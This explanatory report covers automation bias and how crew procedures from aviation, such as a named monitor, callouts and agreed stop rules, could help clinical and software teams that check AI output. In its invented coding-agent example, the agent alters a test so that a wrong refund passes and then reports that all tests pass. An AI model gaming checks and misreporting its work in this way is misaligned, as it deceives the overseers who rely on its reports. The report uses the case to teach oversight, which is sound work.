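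None of the three studies measured automation errors. They counted deaths and complications from all causes, and the errors they describe are human ones. For example, VHA teams reported that briefings had revealed a patient on blood thinners or a missing implant. The team could have found this information in the patient's record or the storeroom, and the briefing brought it to their attention. A briefing is less useful against a misread scan, because the whole team may be unaware of the error.

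### Clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how doctors respond to AI errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

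Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Doctors with unaltered AI advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. About 70 percent of doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

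These averages understate the effect of an error, because three of the flawed group's six cases contained none. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would have averaged 28 points.

The trial had no group of doctors without AI, so the difference combines the effect of receiving bad advice with the effect of missing good advice. Other research suggests that bad advice does harm of its own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made accuracy lower than it was without AI. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training made them less vulnerable.

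Experience gives only partial protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
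|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that relies on a senior doctor to catch the AI's errors should therefore expect to miss many of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) likewise found that experienced pathologists relied less on AI, and warns that they may also ignore good advice. Time pressure made the AI's advice more influential, which is a concern for emergency teams.

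*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which clinicians received advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. So if a nurse reads an AI result aloud, or a junior doctor repeats it as a personal opinion, the rest of the team may be just as likely to accept it.

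Most of this evidence comes from people reading cases on a screen. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which a chatbot assisted some consultations. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying its assessments. But doctors can be influenced by an assessment without copying it, and the researchers did not plant any errors, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors would catch a wrong assessment.

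### Warnings, withheld answers and judging first

Hospitals could warn clinicians about AI errors, show them the AI's reasoning, withhold its less certain answers, or have them commit to a judgment before they see its answer. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but seldom by planting errors in the AI's answers.

Showing clinicians the AI's reasoning has not reliably protected against automation bias, and a plausible explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased AI response often kept their original answer or gave a worse one, and revealing the AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

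In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), researchers randomly assigned clinicians to an ordinary AI system or to one that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present, possibly because they took the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. That would be an omission error like those Skitka's students made.

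Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see an AI's analysis from the start or to write down their own answers first. Doctors in the second group then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyze the case independently before comparing the two views. These doctors scored 75 percent on average without AI and 82 percent with it, while those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

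This is weak evidence against judging first, because the AI scored about 87 percent by itself, so a doctor who copied all its answers would have beaten both groups. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so they could not see which order made doctors better at rejecting bad advice. In cases where doctors had answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps did fall 8 percent of the time, but they rose 36 percent of the time. The trial also does not test the effect of a warning, since all the doctors heard that the AI could make mistakes.

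The most useful finding for designing a procedure was an accidental one, that the AI was much more likely to list all of a doctor's diagnoses if it had seen them. Its list included all three in 48 percent of a sample of 29 cases in which it had received the doctor's answers, compared with 3 percent of 29 matched cases in which it had not. The AI had instructions to analyze the case before considering the doctor's view, but they evidently did not keep the two opinions independent. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report that doctors' input can make an AI system's recommendations better or worse. Teams that want two independent readings therefore have to make sure that neither the doctor nor the AI sees the other's reading until both are complete.

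Recording the first judgment also lets the team review it later. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using AI. Sixty-five became more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The students apparently could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their answers. Experience on the job may not fix this, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that doctors can also have trouble learning from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions.

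None of these trials tested a CRM-style procedure against AI errors. In the AI trials, which measured these errors, clinicians made their decisions individually, with no assigned monitor, required callout or agreed reason to stop. The surgical studies tested team procedures but did not measure AI errors, so any claim that such procedures will reduce these errors is an inference.

### How clinical teams differ from flight crews

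Some cockpit procedures are more likely than others to work in clinical teams, because these teams often lack the conditions that make a procedure work in a cockpit.

| Procedure | Airline cockpit | Clinical team | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | One pilot is always the pilot monitoring | TeamSTEPPS asks everyone to watch out for each other | Name one person to check the AI on each case |
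| Mode callout | Both pilots can see a mode annunciator | The AI's result may reach only one person's screen | Read out the patient, the scan, whether the analysis finished, and the result |
| Challenge | The airline can set a deviation that requires fixed words | CUS supplies the words but not the threshold | List the disagreements that require a halt |
| Takeover | Either pilot can fly the aircraft | A nurse usually can't take over a doctor's decision | Let anyone pause the treatment, and name who resolves the dispute |
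| Practice | Crews return to the simulator regularly | The VHA program had one training day and four coaching calls | Add wrong and missing AI results to regular drills |

The lack of a named monitor is probably the most serious gap. When everyone is responsible for checking the software, each person can assume someone else has done it, as partners did in the experiments on shared monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias. Naming a monitor takes little effort, but that person also needs enough time and knowledge to do the job.

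Clinical teams also change more than flight crews do. The AHA guide says that membership can shift with staff schedules and some members may take part remotely. Airlines handle changing crews by teaching every pilot the same procedures and wording. A hospital has at least as much reason to do this, but it would need many more versions of the procedures, because an operating room, an intensive care unit and a radiology department use different software for different decisions.

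Repeat-backs are the easiest procedure to transfer because hospitals already use them, but they are the least effective at catching AI errors. A second reading by someone who has not seen the AI's answer is harder to arrange but more likely to catch an error.

### An illustration with a stroke team

The following example is invented to show how the pieces could fit together. It is not clinical guidance, and its numbers are hypothetical.

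A woman arrives at a hospital unable to speak and with a weak right arm, which suggests a problem on the left side of her brain. A blocked artery causes most strokes, but some come from bleeding. A drug that dissolves clots can help with a blockage but can worsen bleeding. If the blockage is in a large artery, a specialist may be able to remove the clot through a catheter. The hospital's AI system reads brain scans and reports bleeding and large blockages.

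1. The neurologist examines the patient and says what the scan should show: "Right arm weak, no speech. I expect a problem on the left."
2. The radiologist looks at the scan first, with the AI's result hidden, and enters a reading before anyone opens that result: "No bleeding. Blockage in a large artery on the left." If the scan is unclear, the radiologist says so.
3. The stroke nurse, who is the named monitor, opens the AI's result. The nurse checks the patient's name, the time of the scan and whether the analysis finished, then reads it aloud: "Right patient, current scan, analysis complete. No bleeding. No blockage."
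4. The neurologist compares the two readings with each other and with the examination, and says "match" or "mismatch". Here the readings disagree about the blockage.
5. Any mismatch halts the decision it affects. If the neurologist does not announce it, anyone else can: "Safety issue. The readings disagree about the blockage. Don't stand down the catheter team."

The team would agree on the reasons for a halt in advance:

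- If only one reading shows bleeding, nobody gives the clot-dissolving drug until the team has resolved the disagreement.
- If the readings disagree about a blockage or which side it is on, the catheter team keeps preparing while the radiologist looks again.
- If the AI's result is missing, incomplete or from another scan, the team treats it as no reading, not as a normal one.
- If both readings are normal but the examination strongly suggests a large blockage, a second radiologist looks at the scan.

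The last rule covers cases where the person and the machine make the same mistake. The examination is a separate source of information, like an engine's temperature gauge when a fire message appears.

Delay harms stroke patients, so a halt should stop only the disputed decision. Other staff continue to manage the patient's blood pressure and prepare for treatment. The team also needs a time limit, perhaps three minutes, after which the neurologist decides. During the second look, the radiologist knows what the AI reported and may defer to it. The radiologist should therefore have to point to something on the scan that justifies any change to the reading, and the original reading should stay on record.

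As a rough illustration of what the team might gain, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients have a large blockage, and that the AI and the radiologist each miss ten of them. If their misses are independent, they will both miss the same blockage in only one patient. If the radiologist sees the AI's result first and the correlation between their misses rises to 0.5, they will both miss it in five or six.

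Suppose also that the AI wrongly reports a blockage in 5 percent of the other 900 patients, and the radiologist in 2 percent. If their readings are independent, the two would disagree about 79 or so of the 1,000 patients, 18 of whom would have a blockage. The team would therefore halt for about one patient in 13, and more than three-quarters of these halts would involve no blockage. A team that grew tired of halting might start to ignore mismatches, so the hospital should track how often halts occur and how the team resolves them.

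At night, a small hospital may have no radiologist to read the scan first. The neurologist could then record a reading before opening the AI's result, or at least write down what the examination suggests. A remote radiologist could read the scan later without seeing the AI's result, but too late to stop the first treatment. If nobody on duty can read the scan, the nurse's callout makes the AI's answer known to everyone, but the examination is the only check on it.

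## Using the procedures in teams that work with AI

A stroke team can compare an AI's reading of a scan with the patient. Other teams that check an AI's work also need something to compare it with, and some have much less. Teams face a different problem when the AI takes over part of the monitoring pilot's job and checks the people, who must then decide when to believe it.

### Four procedures for people who check an AI

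A team can start by naming one person to check the AI's work. It should be someone other than the person directing the AI, who worded the request and expects a certain kind of answer. Like the pilot monitoring in a cockpit, the checker has to put off other tasks while the AI does anything that would be hard to undo.

The AI's permissions are the closest thing to a flight mode. They determine whether it may only make suggestions or may also edit files, send messages or spend money. Whoever changes the permissions can announce it, and the checker can read the new setting on a separate screen. The announcement should also name the AI model. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable. Staff could make the same mistake when their office switches to a cheaper AI model.

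Next, the checker compares the output with a source the AI did not produce, such as the original document, a measurement or a hand calculation. The AI's explanation of its answer does not count, nor does its statement that it has checked the answer.

Other evidence is of little use if nobody acts on it. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty non-AI accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

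The team therefore has to agree beforehand which disagreements stop the work. Stopping is usually easier than in a cockpit, because an aircraft has to keep flying while its crew sorts out a problem. But an AI that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete, so the team should also agree how to restore the last good state.

### An illustration with two engineers and a coding agent

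This example and its numbers are invented. Maya and Luis maintain an online shop and want to change how it calculates refunds. They use a coding agent, an AI system that can read a program, change it and run commands. On the "suggest" setting, the agent proposes changes and an engineer applies them. On "edit", it changes the files itself. Maya directs the agent and Luis checks its work.

1. Before the agent starts, Luis works out three refunds by hand from the shop's written policy. For example, a customer who bought an $80 coat with a 25 percent coupon paid $60 and should get $60 back. He saves the answers where the agent can neither read nor change them.
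2. The agent suggests its first changes. Maya reads and applies them, and Luis runs his three cases. The results match his answers.
3. The remaining changes are repetitive, so Maya wants the agent to make them. Before switching, she says, "Moving the agent from suggest to edit, refund folder only." Luis agrees, and she changes the setting.
4. Luis opens the permissions page on his own computer and reads it aloud, including something Maya left out: "Edit is on. Refund folder only. Publishing to the live site is off."
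5. While the agent works, Luis reads the version-control log, in which separate software records every change to every file. He does not rely on the agent's summary.
6. When the agent finishes, Maya returns it to "suggest" and says so. Luis confirms this on his screen and runs his three cases again.

Maya and Luis have agreed to stop the agent if it changes a file outside the folder, alters a test, asks for wider permission, or gets one of Luis's cases wrong. Either can say "stop" and turn off "edit" without the other's consent. They then restore the last working version and discuss what happened afterward.

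Suppose the agent reports that the program passes all its tests. Luis sees in the log that the agent changed one test to accept a refund of $80 for the coat. Publishing the program because of the report would be a commission error. Luis says, "Stop. It changed a test," and turns off "edit".

An omission error would be harder to catch. Suppose the shop's mobile app calculates refunds separately, and the agent updates the website but never mentions the app. Luis and Maya couldn't find the error by reading the log, because every change in it is correct. Luis will find it only if one of his cases goes through the app, so before they start, he and Maya should list every place where the shop calculates refunds.

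The agent may also work faster than Luis can read. If it makes 40 changes an hour and he needs five minutes for each, he can read only 12. Approving the other 28 unread would be like a pilot replying "checked" without looking at the annunciator. Maya could have the agent pause after every ten changes, or she and Luis could sort the changes by how much harm an error would do. Luis would then read every line that moves money or deletes data, and only sample the changes to page layout.

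### When there is no independent source

The comparison with an autopilot works well for permissions, which a screen can list as the annunciator lists flight modes, but less well for everything else. A pilot who knows the active mode and its target can usually predict what the aircraft should do, and can see from the altimeter or airspeed indicator if it is doing something else. An engineer can't tell how an agent will carry out a request just from knowing that it is allowed to edit files.

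The engineers can at least run the program. A team that asks an AI to summarize 500 interviews can check the summary only by reading interviews, and a team that asks for a forecast of next year's sales may have nothing to check it against until next year. If these teams ask the AI again, as they may be tempted to, its second answer may repeat the first mistake.

*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) found that small AI models that read images misread the same items repeatedly, far more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one model misread the same piece of text twice, it gave the same wrong reading 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.6 percent for simulated independent errors. A model from a second family also repeated its misreadings more often than chance would predict, but by a much smaller margin.

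Larger models can repeat a mistake when they check their own work. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles. In one case, a model adjusted a crooked photograph, checked the result and submitted it as level when it was still three degrees off. In tasks where models could adjust something and see the effect, perception errors caused 48 of 63 failures.

A different company's model might catch some of these errors. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, no single model was best at all 21 abilities, so two models could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. But all eight of the original models failed all three attempts at 461 of the 2,876 questions (16 percent), so asking another of those models would not have helped on these questions. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model added to the comparison later, may have solved some of them.

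These experiments tested how models read images, and the models' errors may overlap more or less in text. A team without an independent source should still not treat agreement between AI models like agreement between two people who read separate instruments.

People can read a random sample of the interviews before they see the AI's account of those interviews. If the AI misreported 50 of the 500 interviews, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. If it misreported only 15, a sample of that size would include one less than half the time, and the team would have to read about 90 interviews to have a 95 percent chance. Sampling is therefore practical mainly for catching frequent errors.

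### Rare errors and the people looking for them

The best models now make few errors on simple questions, but the errors are hard to predict. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

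The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the best models probably make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. But each question stood alone, and the models had no tools. An agent that works through dozens of steps has more chances to make mistakes and some chances to notice them, so the scores don't measure a coding agent's error rate.

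People may stop checking an AI's work because they rarely find errors. If an AI is wrong 3 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a checker sees an average of 32 correct answers between errors. A team that tries the AI on 50 tasks has about a one in five chance of seeing no errors at all, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Pilots monitoring a reliable autopilot have the same problem, since they rarely see it fail.

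Irregular errors make the checker's job harder still. If an AI always got dates wrong, people would learn to check the dates. But each of the five best models got at least one right answer in every group of related questions, even the groups where it was inconsistent. An AI's success at one task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at a similar one. The least consistent model that Kelly and colleagues tested got at least one right answer in almost every group, but was consistently right in fewer than one in five.

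Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. So a checker with limited time should look harder at what an AI has read from a chart or photograph than at its arithmetic. For most other tasks, it is safer to choose what to check by how much harm an error would do than by how well the AI has done so far.

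Better AI can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if people check less. The message panel in Skitka's first student experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, and the students went along with an average of 6.4 of them. If an AI fails on three of 100 tasks, at most three errors get through, even if nobody checks. The tasks are very different, so this comparison only illustrates the arithmetic. But the team loses the advantage if it responds by giving the AI a little more than twice as much work, or work in which each error does more harm.

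A team can plant errors, as an airline can do in a simulator, to keep its checker in practice and measure what share of them the checker catches. A colleague might occasionally slip a known mistake into the agent's proposed changes, then remove it before anyone publishes the program. The mistakes should vary, like the staged failures in pilot training.

### Warnings and locks

The history of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires a person to supervise it, gives reason to doubt that warning people to pay attention is enough, even if it is easier than redesigning their work. According to Kahn and colleagues, the company's president tested the system shortly before its first fatal US crash, in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use. In the fatal crash, the driver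 had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 to update their software. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could read a summary of the changes but received no training with the update. Its effect was still unclear when Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024, and US regulators had opened an investigation into it.

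These cases concern people driving alone, so they do not show how a team would respond to the same alerts. They also leave out drivers who heeded a warning, because investigators look at crashes. Still, besides warnings, Tesla's update included suspension, which takes the feature away. A software team could use a similar lock that keeps an agent from moving from "suggest" to "edit" until a second person has confirmed the change on their own computer.

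A team could also require people to explain their approvals. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, cite research by Sun, Li and Bonini in which people who had to explicitly justify their judgments switched to more analytical thinking. Instead of clicking "approve", Luis might have to write what he compared a change with, such as "$60 refund matches the coupon rule in the policy". He could still write this without looking, but he would have to invent a comparison. The cited research was not about AI agents, so a team would need to test whether people catch more errors under this requirement or only write more.

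### Challenging the automation

Mosier and colleagues argue that pilots should monitor and challenge automation just as CRM teaches them to monitor and challenge each other. They wrote their report for the FAA, which was planning an air traffic system in which crews would rely more on computers and less on what they could see outside.

Pilots have to know how an automated system works to judge it in an unusual situation. Mosier and colleagues criticize automation training for teaching step-by-step procedures, which only prepare pilots to operate the system. They want pilots to check that all the relevant displays agree. In the NASA experiments, this check would have shown that the false fire message conflicted with other displays.

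They also give two reasons why pilots may hesitate. Airlines automate a decision partly to reduce human error, so pilots may infer that the machine should be mainly responsible for it. And people who rely on a system for years may lose the skill to recognize when it is wrong. The second problem applies to engineers too. If a coding agent writes nearly everything, the person checking its work gets little practice writing code.

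Unlike a colleague, an ordinary autopilot cannot answer a challenge by giving a reason or admitting a mistake, so pilots who doubt it have to consult another instrument or take over. Shively and colleagues want to change the machine as well as the training.

### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

In 2018, Shively and colleagues at NASA proposed extending CRM to automation that can suggest actions and monitor the crew. Their first requirement is two-way communication. If a passenger falls ill, for example, the automation may have data on the weather and the fuel needed to reach each airport, while the pilot knows more about the nearby hospitals. The pilot needs a way to give the automation that information, and the automation should give the reasons for its suggestions and its level of confidence in them.

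The second requirement is a working agreement, which states in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation might be allowed to follow a route by itself unless it detects a hazard. It must then alert the pilot, who decides whether to continue. An agreement can also set how large a problem must be before the automation alerts the pilot, so that it does not propose a new route for every slight wind shift.

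An agreement for leveling off could read as follows (the example is hypothetical):

- The pilot sets the altitude, and the automation compares it with the clearance that the controller sent by data link.
- At 1,000 feet before the target, the automation announces the altitude and whether the mode that will capture it is armed.
- If the mode is not armed, the automation says so and names the correction.
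- If the pilot does not correct the problem, the automation repeats the warning. The airline decides beforehand whether it may then level the aircraft itself.

Crews rarely catch an omitted check. An automated monitor of this kind would not be subject to boredom, forgetfulness about callouts or fear of offending a superior. But Shively and colleagues recognize that someone still has to listen to it. A human colleague can touch an inattentive pilot on the shoulder, and they ask what the automated equivalent would be.

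The automation can also be wrong, or stop monitoring without anyone noticing. If it speaks only when it finds a problem, pilots can't tell whether silence means that all is well or that the monitor has failed. Shively and colleagues therefore want pilots to have some indication that it is working. The routine announcement at 1,000 feet in the example above would provide one, and its absence would warn pilots of a possible failure.

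Even a working monitor adds little if it relies on the same data as the system it monitors. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a faulty altimeter caused the autothrottle to operate as if the aircraft were landing, and a monitor using the same altimeter would not have detected the error.

Shively and colleagues also want automation to evaluate the pilot's ideas. They suggest a "scratch pad" where the pilot enters a plan and the automation estimates its risk, fuel use and arrival time. Mosier and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Guerlain and others in which a person submits a diagnosis for the computer to criticize. In both designs the person can form a judgment before seeing the machine's, which protects that first judgment from automation bias. The person may still give up a correct judgment when the machine disagrees, as some doctors did after reading an AI's diagnosis.

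The NASA paper sets out ideas for design and training but reports no experiment on whether crews who use them catch more errors. It also assumes that a human leads the team. Manufacturers have had the more radical idea of letting automation make up for the absence of a pilot.

### Flying without a monitoring pilot

*Absence of Pilot Monitoring Affects Scanning Behavior of Pilot Flying* examined what the second pilot contributes by having experienced pilots fly approaches and landings in an Airbus A320 simulator with and without a monitoring pilot. When flying alone, the pilots spent more time looking at secondary instruments and less at the primary ones. They also switched more often between the instruments and the view outside, and looked outside for shorter periods.

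The monitoring pilot therefore seems to help the pilot flying look in the right places, probably by taking over tasks that would otherwise draw their eyes away. This benefit is separate from catching errors, so counting caught errors would not measure it. But the experiment, like Jarvis's, tracked where pilots looked and did not record what they missed.

In research for EASA, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested an arrangement closer to what manufacturers have proposed. Nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit during cruise, as if to rest, and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The pilot flying could call the captain back with a button, but under the experiment's rules the captain could not act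 or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow time to wake up fully.

One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. An automatic alert revealed the mistake, and the pilot quickly switched the autopilot back on. The automation did the monitoring pilot's job because it could detect the change by itself. Participants worried more about errors it might not detect. For example, a pilot might read back a controller's heading correctly but enter a different one. Unless the automation has also received the instruction, it has nothing to compare the entry with.

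Another pilot, while alone, chose to divert to an airport that was closed. He discovered this himself when explaining his decision to the returning captain. The researchers recommend that lone pilots explain problems aloud even when nobody is there. Talking may well help, but this pilot also had to prepare an explanation that a real listener would understand.

The captain's return did not guarantee a good decision. Three of the nine crews left out the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after touchdown, when calculating how much runway they needed. The result ruled out every nearby airport, so they chose to fly about an hour farther to London, although the aircraft's warning system displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had omitted the reversers for extra safety or by mistake.

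The two scenarios also show why it helps to have a definite rule for when to call for help. After the hydraulic failure, an alarm signaled the pilots to call the captain, and most did so immediately. There was no such signal when the passenger fell ill, and the pilots called at very different times. Many said that in real life they would hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without a good reason. A team that works with AI could have the same problem if its rule is to get a second person "when needed".

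The rule that captains had to wait was less successful. Five of the nine captains did not fully follow it in the first scenario, and six did not in the second. It is not surprising that they helped, since they were present, responsible for the flight and watching a colleague struggle.

Nine crews are too few to estimate how often any of these problems would occur. None of them flew the same scenarios with two pilots throughout, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. The captains did not sleep, and everyone knew that something would interrupt the flight. A separate simulator experiment dealt with sleepiness. Its crews found it difficult to work as a team again after the resting pilot returned, although they had no set procedure for the handover briefing (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

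### Where reduced-crew flight stands

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The proposal to leave one pilot alone during cruise is called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). After research on the proposal, EASA concluded that nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots with current cockpits. It listed cross-checks among the main concerns, along with fatigue, drowsiness after waking, undetected incapacitation and pilots' physical needs.

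This finding reflects missing evidence and does not establish how much more dangerous eMCO would be. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned for handovers, so the final risk assessment could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA now wants companies to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove its benefits first in flights with two pilots. Starting with two pilots makes sense because the second can catch the system's errors while the airline learns what they are.

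In June 2025, AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA had paused its research on single-pilot operations. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain at the research stage for years. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* adds three strategic priorities, none of which concerns smaller crews. Work on AI for cockpits continues, however. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving toward separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation.

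In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew long-standing exemptions that let one pilot fly Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the head of the FAA supported exploring another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). Conditions on flying alone are hard to enforce from the ground, and a lone pilot has no colleague in the cockpit to point out that a flight does not meet them.
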